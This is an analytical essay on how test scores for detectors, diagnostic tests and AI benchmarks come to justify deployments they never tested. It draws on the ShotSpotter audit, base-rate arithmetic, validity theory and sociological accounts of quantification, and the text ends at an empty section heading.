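# How evaluation scores come to authorise uses they did not test

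## What an evaluation score reports and what an authorisation requires

Public bodies, companies and armed forces often decide whether to use a system based on its test score. New York City's police department paid for ShotSpotter, a network of microphones used to detect gunfire and alert officers, under a contract with a 90% performance target. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024), the system scored above 90% in all five boroughs between January and June 2023, yet police confirmed only 8% to 13% of its alerts as shootings. In the two months of 2022 that the auditors sampled, they confirmed 20% and 17%. Both the scores and the confirmation rates can be correct, because under the contract's formula missed gunfire lowers the score but false alarms do not.

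The case is part of a wider pattern in which an organisation tests a system under particular conditions and publishes a result, and someone with authority then permits uses that the test did not cover. This is often acceptable, because nobody can test a system in every street or hospital where it will run, so anyone who permits its use has to reason from tested conditions to untested ones. To tell when that reasoning is sound, it helps to separate several things that everyday language does not distinguish.

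### Scores, permission and evidence

An evaluation score is any number produced by a test, such as an accuracy rate, a count of failures or a result on a benchmark (a fixed set of questions or tasks). Every score has test conditions, meaning the version of the system, its settings, the people or cases it was tested on, the task, the checks around the system and the period of the test. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators of language models to record the model version, the provider, the exact code and all relevant settings, because the results may otherwise be impossible to interpret or reproduce later. They also advise evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, because the definition limits the claims the results can support. Their guidance does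 not cover how to interpret the results.

A percentage score can have two meanings. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger universe of similar questions. Evaluators often publish one figure without making clear which they mean. Generalized accuracy has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone who treats a result on 200 questions as a result on all questions of that kind has changed what the score means without adding evidence. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another.

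An authorisation is a decision, made by a body with the power to make it, to let people use, buy, sell or release a system. People may or may not see that decision as legitimate. The sociologist Mark Suchman defined legitimacy in 1995 as "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms and beliefs of some social system. In *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016), Deephouse, Bundy, Suchman and colleagues shorten this to perceived appropriateness. They also observe that people often take an organisation for granted because an influential body, such as a state agency, has recently checked it. An authorisation can therefore create legitimacy as well as draw on it.

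Warrant is the support that evidence gives to a claim. In *Defending Science — Within Reason*, the philosopher Susan Haack (1999) distinguishes warrant, which concerns how good the evidence is, from acceptance, which concerns the claim's standing in a scientific community. Haack (2001) explains in *Clues to the Puzzle of Scientific Evidence* that warrant comes in degrees and changes with time. It also depends partly on how much of the relevant evidence a person or group has. On that account, a score can be perfectly secure and still give little warrant to a decision, because it leaves out most of the evidence relevant to that decision.

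Legitimacy and warrant do not always occur together. Haack concedes that some theories become accepted and even entrenched on flimsy evidence, and the same can happen to a procurement figure that everyone has stopped questioning. A well-supported claim can also fail to persuade anyone. Deephouse and colleagues quote Hirsch and Andrews's distinction between challenges to an organisation's performance and challenges to its values, in which critics reject the mission however well the organisation carries it out. Residents who do not want microphones on their street could raise a values challenge against a gunshot detector with an excellent record, and better test results would not answer their objection.

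### One detector, two populations

Much of the trouble with scores comes from a small piece of arithmetic. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a detector flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves alone. Accuracy is the share of all its verdicts, positive and negative, that are right. The base rate, which doctors call prevalence, is the share of the population that truly has the feature in question. Positive predictive value is the share of the detector's alerts that are correct. (AI researchers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".)

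Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity is run on two sets of 10,000 cases, one in which half the cases are positive and one in which 1% are.

| | Half positive | One in a hundred positive |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 5,000 | 100 |
| Non-cases | 5,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct alerts | 4,500 | 90 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 10 |
| False alerts | 250 | 495 |
| Non-cases left alone | 4,750 | 9,405 |
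| Positive predictive value | 4,500 of 4,750 = 94.7% | 90 of 585 = 15.4% |
| Accuracy | 9,250 of 10,000 = 92.5% | 9,495 of 10,000 = 94.95% |

The detector is the same in both columns. What changes is the supply of non-cases. Five per cent of 5,000 is a small number of false alerts beside 4,500 correct ones; five per cent of 9,900 swamps the 90 correct alerts that a hundred true cases can yield. The general formula, as Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give it, is

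positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)].

For this detector, false alerts outnumber correct ones as soon as fewer than about one case in 19 is positive.

Accuracy is more misleading because it rises as true cases get rarer, even though a smaller share of the alerts are correct. Grunau and Linn (2018) show in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* that accuracy equals specificity + (sensitivity − specificity) × base rate. Here that is 0.95 − 0.05 × base rate, so accuracy approaches 95% as the base rate falls. At the base rate in the right-hand column, a device that never raised an alert would be 99% accurate.

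Researchers often set the base rate in a test themselves by choosing how many sick and healthy people to recruit, for reasons that may include budget and convenience. The accuracy they publish is a weighted average that reflects this mix. Grunau and Linn rework a textbook study of the exercise electrocardiogram, a heart test, in which 65% of the 350 patients had coronary disease and accuracy was 71%. Among patients of whom 5% have the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity give an accuracy of 89%, but only 30 of every 116 positive results are correct. Where 90% have it, accuracy drops to 63%, but nearly every positive result is correct.

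All this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes. Textbooks usually treat them as stable. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, a paper on diagnostic statistics, states that they are stable only if nothing but disease status affects the test's outcome. A noisier street or a different group of patients can break that condition, and then the table above overstates the detector's performance.

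Readers of scores do not make these corrections by instinct. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave eight problems of this type to 30 physicians and 56 students. One concerned coronavirus testing. Germany's Robert Koch Institute had already shown that when a rapid test has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, 2% of its positive results are right if 5 people in 10,000 carry the virus, and 81.6% are right if 1,000 do. Depending on the problem, between 65% and 93% of the participants answered wrongly. Physicians as a group did not do significantly better than students, though specialists and senior doctors did better than residents. The sample is small, and the physicians came from two local hospitals, but the finding fits decades of earlier work, including a study in which 79% of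 160 gynaecologists got a breast-cancer problem wrong. A common mistake is to read sensitivity as if it were positive predictive value. An official makes the same mistake by taking "it catches 90% of cases" to mean "90% of its alerts are right".

Many detectors produce a quantity rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alert. Monaghan and colleagues illustrate this with a study of 2,162 men who had prostate biopsies. The measure was the level of a prostate protein in the blood divided by the size of the gland. With the threshold at 0.05, the test flagged 99.6% of the men with significant cancer and correctly cleared 3% of those without it. Raising the threshold on the same blood samples to 0.08 changed these figures to 98% and 16%, and raising it to 0.15 changed them to 72% and 57%. A sensitivity of 98% therefore describes the test at a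 particular threshold. Whoever sets that threshold has to decide how many needless biopsies are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, and no amount of test data can settle that.

### Who gives permission

Even if nobody disputes the detector's 92.5%, a regulator still has to ask whether the benefit of allowing it on the market, for a stated purpose and a stated group of people, outweighs the harm. That depends heavily on what follows a false alert, which might be a second look at a scan or might be surgery. A purchaser has to ask whether the product meets a need well enough to justify its price, when the same money could buy something else. The commander has to decide whether to use this weapon against this target now, with these civilians nearby. An AI company's release committee has to decide whether to make a model public, given what some users will try to do with it and how well the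 safeguards are likely to hold. The percentage is relevant to all four decisions, but none of the four can learn from it what a mistake would lead to in their setting, what would happen without the system, or how much harm is acceptable.

People who rely on the same evaluation may need different percentages from it. According to *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve*, health-policy bodies typically want sensitivity and specificity, while clinicians and patients need predictive values. Most evaluations of diagnostic tests concentrate on sensitivity and specificity. In a recruitment example from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a firm that fears overlooking strong candidates should care most about recall, while one that wants to keep out unqualified candidates should care about precision. The two firms could reasonably reach opposite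 decisions about the same product from the same results.

Sometimes the body that authorises a use has no power to consider the score. The New York City Comptroller's office, which had published the critical audit a year earlier, refused to register the police department's new ShotSpotter agreement (*Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, 2025). It refused because the renewal included an option for an extra year that procurement rules did not allow, and because the police had signed it without the required legal approvals. The office stated that the audit was not a factor because its power to register contracts covers only procedure.

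### Informing, justifying and replacing

A score informs a decision when the people deciding weigh it with whatever else they know and could still go either way. Evaluators generally intend scores to be used like this. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NIST hopes that sound benchmark practice will inform decisions about buying and introducing AI, and adds that such tests cannot meet every objective of an evaluation.

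A score justifies a decision, rather than informing it, when the people responsible cite it to defend a choice they had already made. Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argues that organisations gain legitimacy by adopting rules that their surroundings regard as rational, and a published test result can serve that purpose well. The two uses can be hard to tell apart from outside, since the same figure appears in the same report. If a purchase would have gone ahead even with a worse result, the score did not inform the decision. The score may still be good evidence, since its strength as evidence does not depend on the motives of the person citing it. But people who have already decided have less reason to look for evidence against their choice.

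A number replaces judgement when a rule turns it directly into an outcome. Under New York's contract, if the detector fell short of 90% in a borough in at least two months of a quarter, the city earned a credit worth two weeks of fees for that borough. No official had to decide whether the service had been poor. This is sensible for a modest refund, because the supplier knows the terms in advance and nobody can bend them later. But the people who drafted the 2021 renewal had already exercised judgement when they chose what the formula would count, and they left out false alarms.

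## The chain of reasoning from a score to permission to deploy

A contract like New York's rests on the unstated claim that a detector that misses little gunfire is worth paying for. Anyone who moves from a score to permission to deploy relies on at least six claims of this kind, which people rarely write down. An invented case helps to show what each claim does.

A city housing department receives 5,000 repair requests a month from its tenants. About 300 are urgent: a smell of gas, a dead boiler in January, water near a fuse box. Clerks read the requests in order of arrival, and the department is considering software that would pick out the urgent ones for a same-day visit. The supplier tried the software on 2,000 old requests from another city. Clerks there had marked 400 of them urgent, and the software flagged 376 of those, or 94%. The department's argument then runs like this:

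1. The 94% measures what the department needs to know, namely how many dangerous faults the software will catch (the measure premise).
2. The software that the supplier tested, with its settings, is the software that the department will run (the system premise).
3. The department's tenants, buildings and requests resemble those in the test (the conditions premise).
4. The department will use the software for the job that the supplier tested (the task premise).
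5. The checks that surrounded the software in the test will still surround it in use (the procedure premise).
6. A result of 94% is good enough to make the risk of deployment acceptable (the sufficiency premise).

Therefore this deployment may go ahead.

### What would support or defeat each premise

The supplier scored its software against the clerks' markings, and clerks make mistakes. A tenant may describe a cracked flue so mildly that no clerk marks it urgent. Repair crews' records would support the measure premise if the requests the software flagged were the ones where crews found a hazard. The premise would fail if the software had mostly learned to recognise angry writing, which clerks also tend to mark urgent. If the department cares about wasted visits, the 94% is the wrong number in any case, because it leaves out false alarms, as the gunshot formula did.

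The system premise is the easiest to check, by comparing the version number and settings in the test report with those in the purchase order. It no longer holds if there is a new release, or if a manager raises the threshold on the old one, perhaps because the crews are overstretched. The supplier can often fix this in an afternoon by running the same 2,000 requests again.

A resemblance on paper is weak evidence for the conditions premise. Both cities may have 40,000 tenants and ageing boilers, but tenants in the test city typed their requests into a web form, while a third of the department's tenants telephone and a clerk types a summary. Testing the software on a sample of the department's own requests would settle whether the premise holds, provided that the people who label them have not seen the software's output. If the software catches nearly all the typed emergencies but only 70%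 of the telephoned ones, the premise is false for the tenants who telephone, who may well be the oldest.

Suppose the software passes on all these counts, and after six months a manager proposes to close every request it doesn't flag. The system and the tenants are the same, but the job has changed from putting requests in order to deciding which ones need no visit. A test of the first job has little bearing on the second, which depends on how many real faults, urgent or not, are among the unflagged requests. To support the task premise, the supplier would have to test the decision to close those requests.

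The procedure premise is that the people around the software will work as they did in testing. In the test city, clerks still read every request by the end of the day, so an emergency that the software missed waited a few hours. If the housing department cuts its clerks to save money, the same emergency may wait ten working days. The 94% score would stay the same, but each error could do many times more harm. The remaining clerks may also read less carefully once they know that a machine has already sorted the requests. A trial with the reduced staffing would support the premise. Without one, the premise fails if the staffing plan differs from the test city's.

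The remaining premise is sufficiency. Missing 6% of 300 urgent requests means about 18 misses a month. The supplier tested only 400 urgent requests, so from sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 25. Whether this is tolerable depends on what the department does now. If a report of gas can lie at the bottom of the clerks' pile for four days, 18 misses might be a great improvement. A comparison with the present arrangement would support the premise, as would a limit on misses that someone answerable for the outcome set before seeing the result.

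If a premise is false, the argument fails, but this does not show that the deployment is a bad idea. The department might have other evidence that the software is safe, but it could not base its permission on the 94% score.

### Validity as an argument

The theory behind this reconstruction comes from psychology, where researchers measure things they cannot observe directly, such as anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl called such a thing a construct in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They wrote that a construct does not reduce to observations, and that researchers combine it with other constructs in a network that yields predictions about what they can observe (passage quoted in Reynolds, *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, 2026). If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, its scores should rise before an operation and track other signs of anxiety more closely than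 they track vocabulary.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and checked whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. For safety concepts, the rankings often agreed only weakly. The benchmarks are not necessarily faulty, since their designers may have used the same name for different things, but a buyer who sees only the name can't tell. One social bias benchmark ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks did than like the other bias benchmarks did. Companies releasing commercial models often report it as their only bias result.

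Messick widened the idea in 1995. He treated validity as a single judgement about what a score means and how people may use it, based on the test's content, how people arrive at their answers, the test's internal structure, its relations with outside measures, and the consequences of using it. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) turned this into a working method. The person proposing a use states the inferences and assumptions that lead from the score to that use, then supports each one, with stronger support for more ambitious claims. The six premises form an argument of this kind, and its conclusion is permission to deploy.

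The further a claim reaches beyond the test, the more support it needs. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The claim that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook needs little further support, but the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert needs a great deal. Kane also held that strong evidence for one part of an argument cannot make up for weakness in another. A test on 50,000 typed requests would make the housing department's 94% figure more precise but would provide no evidence about requests made by telephone.

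Two objections to Kane's approach bear mainly on the measure premise. The psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if the attribute exists and causes the differences in scores, regardless of how people use the scores. Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher of machine learning, objects that a list of inferences cannot explain what a word like "reasoning" means when applied to a model, and wants something closer to Cronbach and Meehl's network. Someone who accepted either objection would still need the other five premises before letting anyone use the software.

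### Who decides what counts as similar

The sociologist Trevor Pinch (1993) described the same problem in engineering. He argued that everyone who relies on a test projects from the test to actual use, judging that the two are similar in the ways that matter. In *Put to the Test*, Marres and Stark (2020) place Pinch and Donald MacKenzie, who studied disputes over missile tests, among the sociologists who began in the 1980s to treat tests as the engineer's counterpart of laboratory experiments. MacKenzie argued that logic and reality alone cannot explain why people accept most test results as fact. Acceptance also depends on practitioners' shared conventions about what counts as adequate testing, which a determined critic can always challenge.

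A puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955 shows why a test result alone cannot establish which similarities matter. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined until later and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is therefore also grue, but the two descriptions lead to different predictions about the next emerald examined after that date. Reynolds points out that test results also fit more than one description. A model that passes a set of legal questions may be good at legal reasoning, at answering questions when someone supplies the relevant text, or at recognising questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every item in the test. They lead to different predictions when a lawyer asks the model to find the current law for itself, and more questions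 of the same type would not show which description is right.

In practice, people often decide what is similar after they have seen the result. Hetland (2011), in *The User Paradox in Technology Testing*, draws on close to thirty years of following technology trials and describes how experimenters tend to blame a failure on the way they set up the trial rather than on the technology. They seldom question the setup after a success. Hetland also quotes Pinch's remark that the issue in usability trials is "the projection from test to actual use of the user". A manufacturer cannot be sure that customers will do what the trial participants did. The housing department is in the same position with its clerks, so the procedure premise needs evidence about people as well as software.

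### Sound inferences that do not join up

Kane's warning about weak links takes for granted that the links form a chain. Reynolds questions this, because in AI the evidence usually comes from separate studies by different organisations, and someone assembles it afterwards. The central claim is that

Warr(C₁) and Warr(C₂) do not entail Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

A person can combine two inferences into a longer one by starting the second from the conclusion of the first. The evidence for each of the two can be strong enough for its intended use even when the longer inference has no support.

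The chain of reasoning usually fails because one study's conclusion doesn't match the next study's starting point. Reynolds describes the end of each inference by the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. If any of these changes between one inference and the next, separate evidence is needed to connect them. Strictly, the formula covers only inferences that do match but still fail to carry support from one to the next. However, a changed object, population or outcome is a much easier mistake to make, because a shared phrase like "legal tasks" hides it.

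Reynolds illustrates this with a law firm in Ontario. A developer reports that its base model scores highly on a test of legal reasoning that supplies the materials needed for each question. The firm is considering a product built on that model, which searches a legal database and drafts a one-page memo for a lawyer to check line by line. Suppose the model answers 90% of the test questions correctly, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in the product's drafts. These results don't establish that the checked memos are reliable, because the developer didn't test searching and the study of lawyers counted only invented citations. The product might fail to find the controlling case on 20% of requests, and when a case is missing, there is no suspicious citation for the lawyer to notice. A fifth of the finished memos would then be defective, even though both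 results were correct.

Companies selling legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinated (invented) material, saying that the tools draw on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues (2025) then found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The firm would do better to test the whole arrangement on its own work. In Reynolds's example, it takes 400 past requests, half asking whether a termination clause is enforceable and half asking how much notice an employee is due. Before looking at any output, it sets two conditions for each kind of request. The test must show with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of memos are defective after review, and every citation that remains must lead to a source. The firm also repeats the test with irrelevant cases mixed into the search results. Reynolds states that the figures below are invented.

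| Kind of request | Defective drafts, of 200 | Defective after review | Dead citations left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 | 1 | 0 | Supported (rate below 2.35%) |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 | 2 | 0 | Unresolved (rate below 3.11%) |
| Notice period | 52 | 18 | 2 | Defeated (rate above 5.90%) |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 | 24 | 3 | Defeated (rate above 8.41%) |

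The firm may reasonably go on to consider the product for termination clauses, with the same version and the same review. It has no grounds for using it on notice periods, although both are employment law and the same lawyers do the checking. The benchmark contributed nothing to these conclusions. The firm tested one product, whose benchmark score was the same for all 400 requests, so the score could not explain which memos failed. The local study would support the same permission if the developer had never published a score. Reynolds calls this replacement, as distinct from confirmation. A company that cites a good benchmark result and a good local trial together may appear to have a chain of evidence, even though the two are unrelated and only the trial is useful.

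Two studies can also match on all five points and still mislead. Imagine a high-scoring product and a low-scoring one, each producing 100 drafts. The first has 10 defective drafts and the second 40, and reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Multiplying suggests that one defect will survive from the better product and four from the worse. But suppose the better product fails mainly by leaving out cases, which reviewers rarely notice, so that they catch 6 of its 10 defects, while they catch 39 of the other product's 40 because those are obvious inventions. Then four defects survive from the "better" product and one from the "worse". In symbols, the correct calculation is

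P(final defect | score) = Σ P(final defect | draft, score) × P(draft | score),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the draft. Anyone who uses the overall catch rate has dropped "score" from the first factor. That is legitimate only if, once the state of the draft is known, the product's score tells nothing more about how well review will work.

Average scores can hide such a problem. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and made 32 comparisons between models' results with and without it. Average scores typically moved by less than one percentage point, while results on individual questions moved by nearly seven, with gains and losses cancelling out. A buyer who sees only the average cannot tell whether the questions that got worse resemble the buyer's own work. The developer could find out which questions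 got worse, but does not know what the buyer's work looks like.

### How much support benchmarks usually come with

Benchmark papers often lack some of the evidence that these premises need. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 articles introducing language-model benchmarks, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Bean and colleagues observe that without these, one system's win over another could be luck. On a 200-question test, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about five and a half points either way, so a rival's 84% may be only weak evidence that it is the better system.

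Support for the measure premise was only somewhat stronger. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness". Just over half of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its target. On the task premise, fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. Seemingly harmless choices of material can also make a score misleading. For example, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good result on its questions is a poor guide to performance on larger numbers.

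These percentages are less certain than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers who coded the same articles reached only moderate agreement, and evaluators may have improved their practices since 2024. The articles are also research papers, whose authors mostly wanted to compare models and had no deployment in mind. Their missing evidence is therefore easier to excuse, but it is a bigger problem for an official who relies on their numbers.

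### The case for relying on benchmarks anyway

Defenders of benchmarks can fairly object that all use of evidence involves extrapolation. A bridge engineer relies on tests of steel samples, and a doctor treats patients who were not in the trial. Anyone who rejected every score because use differs from testing would have to reject that evidence too, and would be left with anecdotes and sales claims, which require more extrapolation from less evidence. Researchers also understand well when a score generalises to further cases of the same kind, as Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. One requirement is that developers keep the test data out of the model's training.

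Benchmarks also have a record of guiding progress. The best-known evidence comes from image recognition. Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and for a smaller collection called CIFAR-10. Researchers had been tuning their systems to the original tests for years, so the published scores might have become meaningless. Accuracy on the new ImageNet photographs fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models kept almost exactly the same order. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that this happened because competing models agreed in their predictions far more than their accuracy alone would imply. They proved that such similarity limits how far repeated use of one test can mislead. Salaudeen and colleagues add that methods which improve results on several benchmarks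 tend to help on new tasks, and that a benchmark too weak to support an ambitious claim may still support a modest one.

The computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo, a co-author of the studies by Desai and Salaudeen, accepts both this defence and the criticism. Koyejo argues in *Compass and certificate* that the two sides are talking about different uses of the same score. A developer who wants to know whether this month's model beats last month's needs a compass, and can tolerate a score that is ten points off if the error is the same for every model. Someone deciding whether a system is safe to allow needs a certificate, which requires the score itself to be accurate. A wrong certificate also tends to harm people who had no part in the measurement, while a developer misled by a compass usually loses some training time.

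If three suppliers had run the same test, the defence would give the housing department good reason to start with the one that scored highest. But a fall of 11 points, the smaller of the ImageNet losses, would lower the software's score from 94% to 83% and raise the number of missed emergencies from 18 a month to 51. All three suppliers' scores could fall without changing their order, so the department could choose the best of the three and still approve software that misses far more emergencies than it expected.

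Even the ordering is less dependable than the ImageNet result suggests. Koyejo calls that result a proof of possibility because it concerns one kind of change, a fresh and harder sample of the same task. If some developers train for the test more than others, the ordering goes wrong. Desai and colleagues found weak agreement among safety benchmarks, so the choice of benchmark can determine which model looks safest. Jung and colleagues (2026), whose work Reynolds reports, ranked language models by their scores on psychological questionnaires about sexism and racism and by their behaviour in related tasks, and found that the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

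The department can run the software alongside its clerks for a few months and count the misses before any tenant's safety depends on it. Regulators can seldom do this for a product that thousands of organisations will use in thousands of ways, and suppliers will tune their systems to whatever threshold the rule sets. Certificates exist in some regulated fields, such as aviation and medical devices, but Koyejo acknowledges that people mostly do not yet know how to build them for open-ended AI systems.

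## Why institutions accept numbers as grounds for permission

An official can act on a score without checking any of the six premises. Historians and sociologists began explaining why people accept this long before anyone tested a language model, and their examples are mostly dams, schools and company accounts. Their explanations differ, and the right remedy depends on which one fits the case.

### Distrust and impersonal rules

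In 1936 the US Congress required the Army Corps of Engineers to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs before anyone could authorise it. The historian Theodore Porter covers this history in a chapter of *Trust in Numbers* (1995) and retells it in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996). In the 1996 account, congressmen wanted projects for their districts and seldom questioned the Corps's arithmetic. Electric utilities and railways did question it, because public dams and canals competed with them. The utilities complained that the Corps ignored how demand for power varies through the day, and the railways disputed its forecasts of freight. They won few of these disputes, but they made it very hard for the Corps to defend a decision as a matter of judgement.

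Porter argues that experts whom outsiders trust can decide by judgement, but experts with powerful critics cannot, because a critic can call any judgement biased. A number produced by a rule looks as if nobody chose it, so officials exposed to such criticism adopt rules and numbers, sometimes setting aside what they know. American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures mean little without interpretation, but lost to regulators who wanted standard categories. Leading physicists do not face this pressure. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*, highlights its last chapter, which describes how high-energy physicists rely on detailed knowledge of one another's reliability.

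If Porter is right, the agencies under the most attack will rely most on scores. They will also prefer a standard score from elsewhere to a local assessment that fits their case better, because nobody can accuse them of tailoring it. A fixed cut-off will tend to replace argument about the sufficiency premise, since "at least 90%" is easier to defend than one person's view that a risk is acceptable.

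The best objection is that the distrust may be deserved. In Triple Canopy's interview *The Greatest Number*, Porter grants that personal discretion is especially bad for people whom others see as different, even where nobody means harm, and suggests letting professional judgement temper the rules. A rule can also give more than one answer. When the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California, a presidential directive made the decision depend on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control. The agencies calculated those benefits by different methods and got contradictory results, and the fight lasted more than a decade.

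### Turning different things into one quantity

In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens describe the earlier step that makes a single number possible, which they call commensuration. People express things that differ in kind as amounts of one thing and then compare the amounts. They do this because it greatly reduces the information that a decision-maker has to handle, but it also hides whatever the common measure leaves out. In *A Sociology of Quantification* (2008), they add that making things comparable takes a lot of work, which later users of the number easily overlook.

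The housing department's 94%, for example, counts a gas leak and a dead boiler as one urgent request each, so software that missed 24 gas leaks would score the same as software that missed 24 boilers. On Espeland and Stevens's account, scores should be easy to use outside the settings that produced them. A buyer can compare one supplier's 94% with another's 91% even though the clerks in the two test cities judged urgency differently. The measure premise is the most likely to go unexamined, because someone who reads only the percentage has no reason to ask how many of the missed requests were gas leaks.

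But officials already have to weigh gas leaks against boilers when they decide how many repair crews to hire, and refusing to put the two on one scale only hides how they weighed them. They can also undo much of the damage from combining the two by asking for separate figures. For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues spoke to a research scientist who builds safety benchmarks for a company and rarely reports just one number, because one measure often improves while another gets worse. The company's developers find this maddening because they want a single number to optimise.

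### Appearing proper

Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations gain legitimacy from procedures that others regard as rational, but that these procedures are general and often get in the way of particular jobs. An organisation would work badly if it enforced them strictly and look negligent if it dropped them, so many keep the procedure on paper and let staff work in their own way, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Outsiders usually take the paperwork at face value. In one of their examples, a company's economic forecasts can reassure investors even though "no one may read, understand, or believe them", and if the plan fails, managers can cite the forecasts as proof that they were prudent.

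If scores work like this, having a score will matter more than what the score is. The organisation will go on citing it after the software or the staffing has changed, because a new test could only cause trouble. Meyer and Rowan expected organisations of this kind to avoid real inspection, and noted that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. The procedure premise is the most obvious one to fail. The permission is for a process in which a clerk reads every request, but the clerk has 300 to get through and reads only the ones at the top.

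Meyer and Rowan had in mind organisations whose results are hard to judge, such as schools. They expected efficiency to matter more where customers can easily evaluate what they get. A gunshot detector may be closer to that case, because people can tell when it misses a shot they all heard. They also took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall, since people who trust one another may work better than people under constant inspection. The article offers propositions and suggests ways to test them. It is much easier to call a test a ceremony after the event than to say beforehand what a genuine test would look like.

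### Comfort from checking

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power studied the spread of auditing from company accounts into British hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors cannot inspect everything an organisation does, so they often check instead whether it has control procedures and whether its records show that people followed them. Organisations then arrange their work to leave suitable records. Readers of a clean report feel reassured although they never see the work and may not know what the auditors examined. Power worries that auditing can provide this reassurance without producing much knowledge.

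Porter explains why published company accounts contain so little frank opinion. Auditors can strain their relationship with a client by saying it is nearly bankrupt, and may be sued if they wrongly say it is sound. Regulators also prefer standard categories. The resulting accounts can be very misleading even when they are fully legal.

If Power's argument holds for scores, each body will probably check whether the one before it carried out an evaluation, and pay less attention to the results. The city's auditor confirms that the housing department has a test report, and the council notes that the auditor was satisfied. By then, "tested on 2,000 requests from another city" has been reinterpreted as "tested", although nobody has said anything false.

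But some checking does produce knowledge. Ordinary public auditors found the gap between New York's gunshot scores and what police could confirm. Comfort can also be justified, and comparing what the auditors approved with what happened later shows whether it is.

### Less suspicious explanations

Relying on a score may be sensible, though all four accounts can make it look like a failing. Suppose a city is considering 100 software products, of which 60 would work well there. Each good product it approves saves $100,000, and each bad one costs $200,000. Approving all of them would lose $2 million, so without a test the city should refuse them all. Suppose also that 90% of the good products and 40% of the bad ones pass a published benchmark. If the city approves every product that passes, it gets 54 good products and 16 bad ones, for a net gain of $2.2 million. Trying out those 70 products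 locally would cost $50,000 each, or $3.5 million in total, and even a perfect trial could prevent only the $3.2 million in losses from the bad ones. The city therefore does best to rely on the benchmark alone, even though nearly a quarter of its approvals will be mistakes.

This defence depends on the figures. If a bad product cost more than about $340,000, approving on the benchmark alone would lose money and the trial would be worth its price. The city also has to know that the benchmark passes 90% of good products and 40% of bad ones in a city like this one, and that kind of evidence is usually missing. Skipping the trial saves the department money, but it may not make sense for the tenants, who live with the missed gas leaks.

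Officials may also misunderstand the number. Most of the physicians and students whom Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel tested got diagnostic problems wrong, and there is no reason to expect a procurement committee to do better. If this is the main problem, it is easy to fix with training and with reports that give the positive predictive value at the local base rate. In that case, people who are better at arithmetic should make the mistake less often, and it should largely disappear once someone explains it.

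A third defence draws the opposite lesson from Porter's history, that numbers move power away from the people who hold the permission. The utilities could attack the Corps's estimates because the Corps had to explain how it made them. Had its engineers relied on experience, their opponents would have had little to attack except the engineers' character. A published score likewise gives critics something definite to recalculate, as city auditors have done with police technology. But this works only if outsiders can get the method and the data, and can afford someone to work through them. Railways and electric companies could, but a tenants' association probably can't. A supplier that publishes a percentage but keeps the test confidential has given critics very little to check.

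### Evidence from experiments

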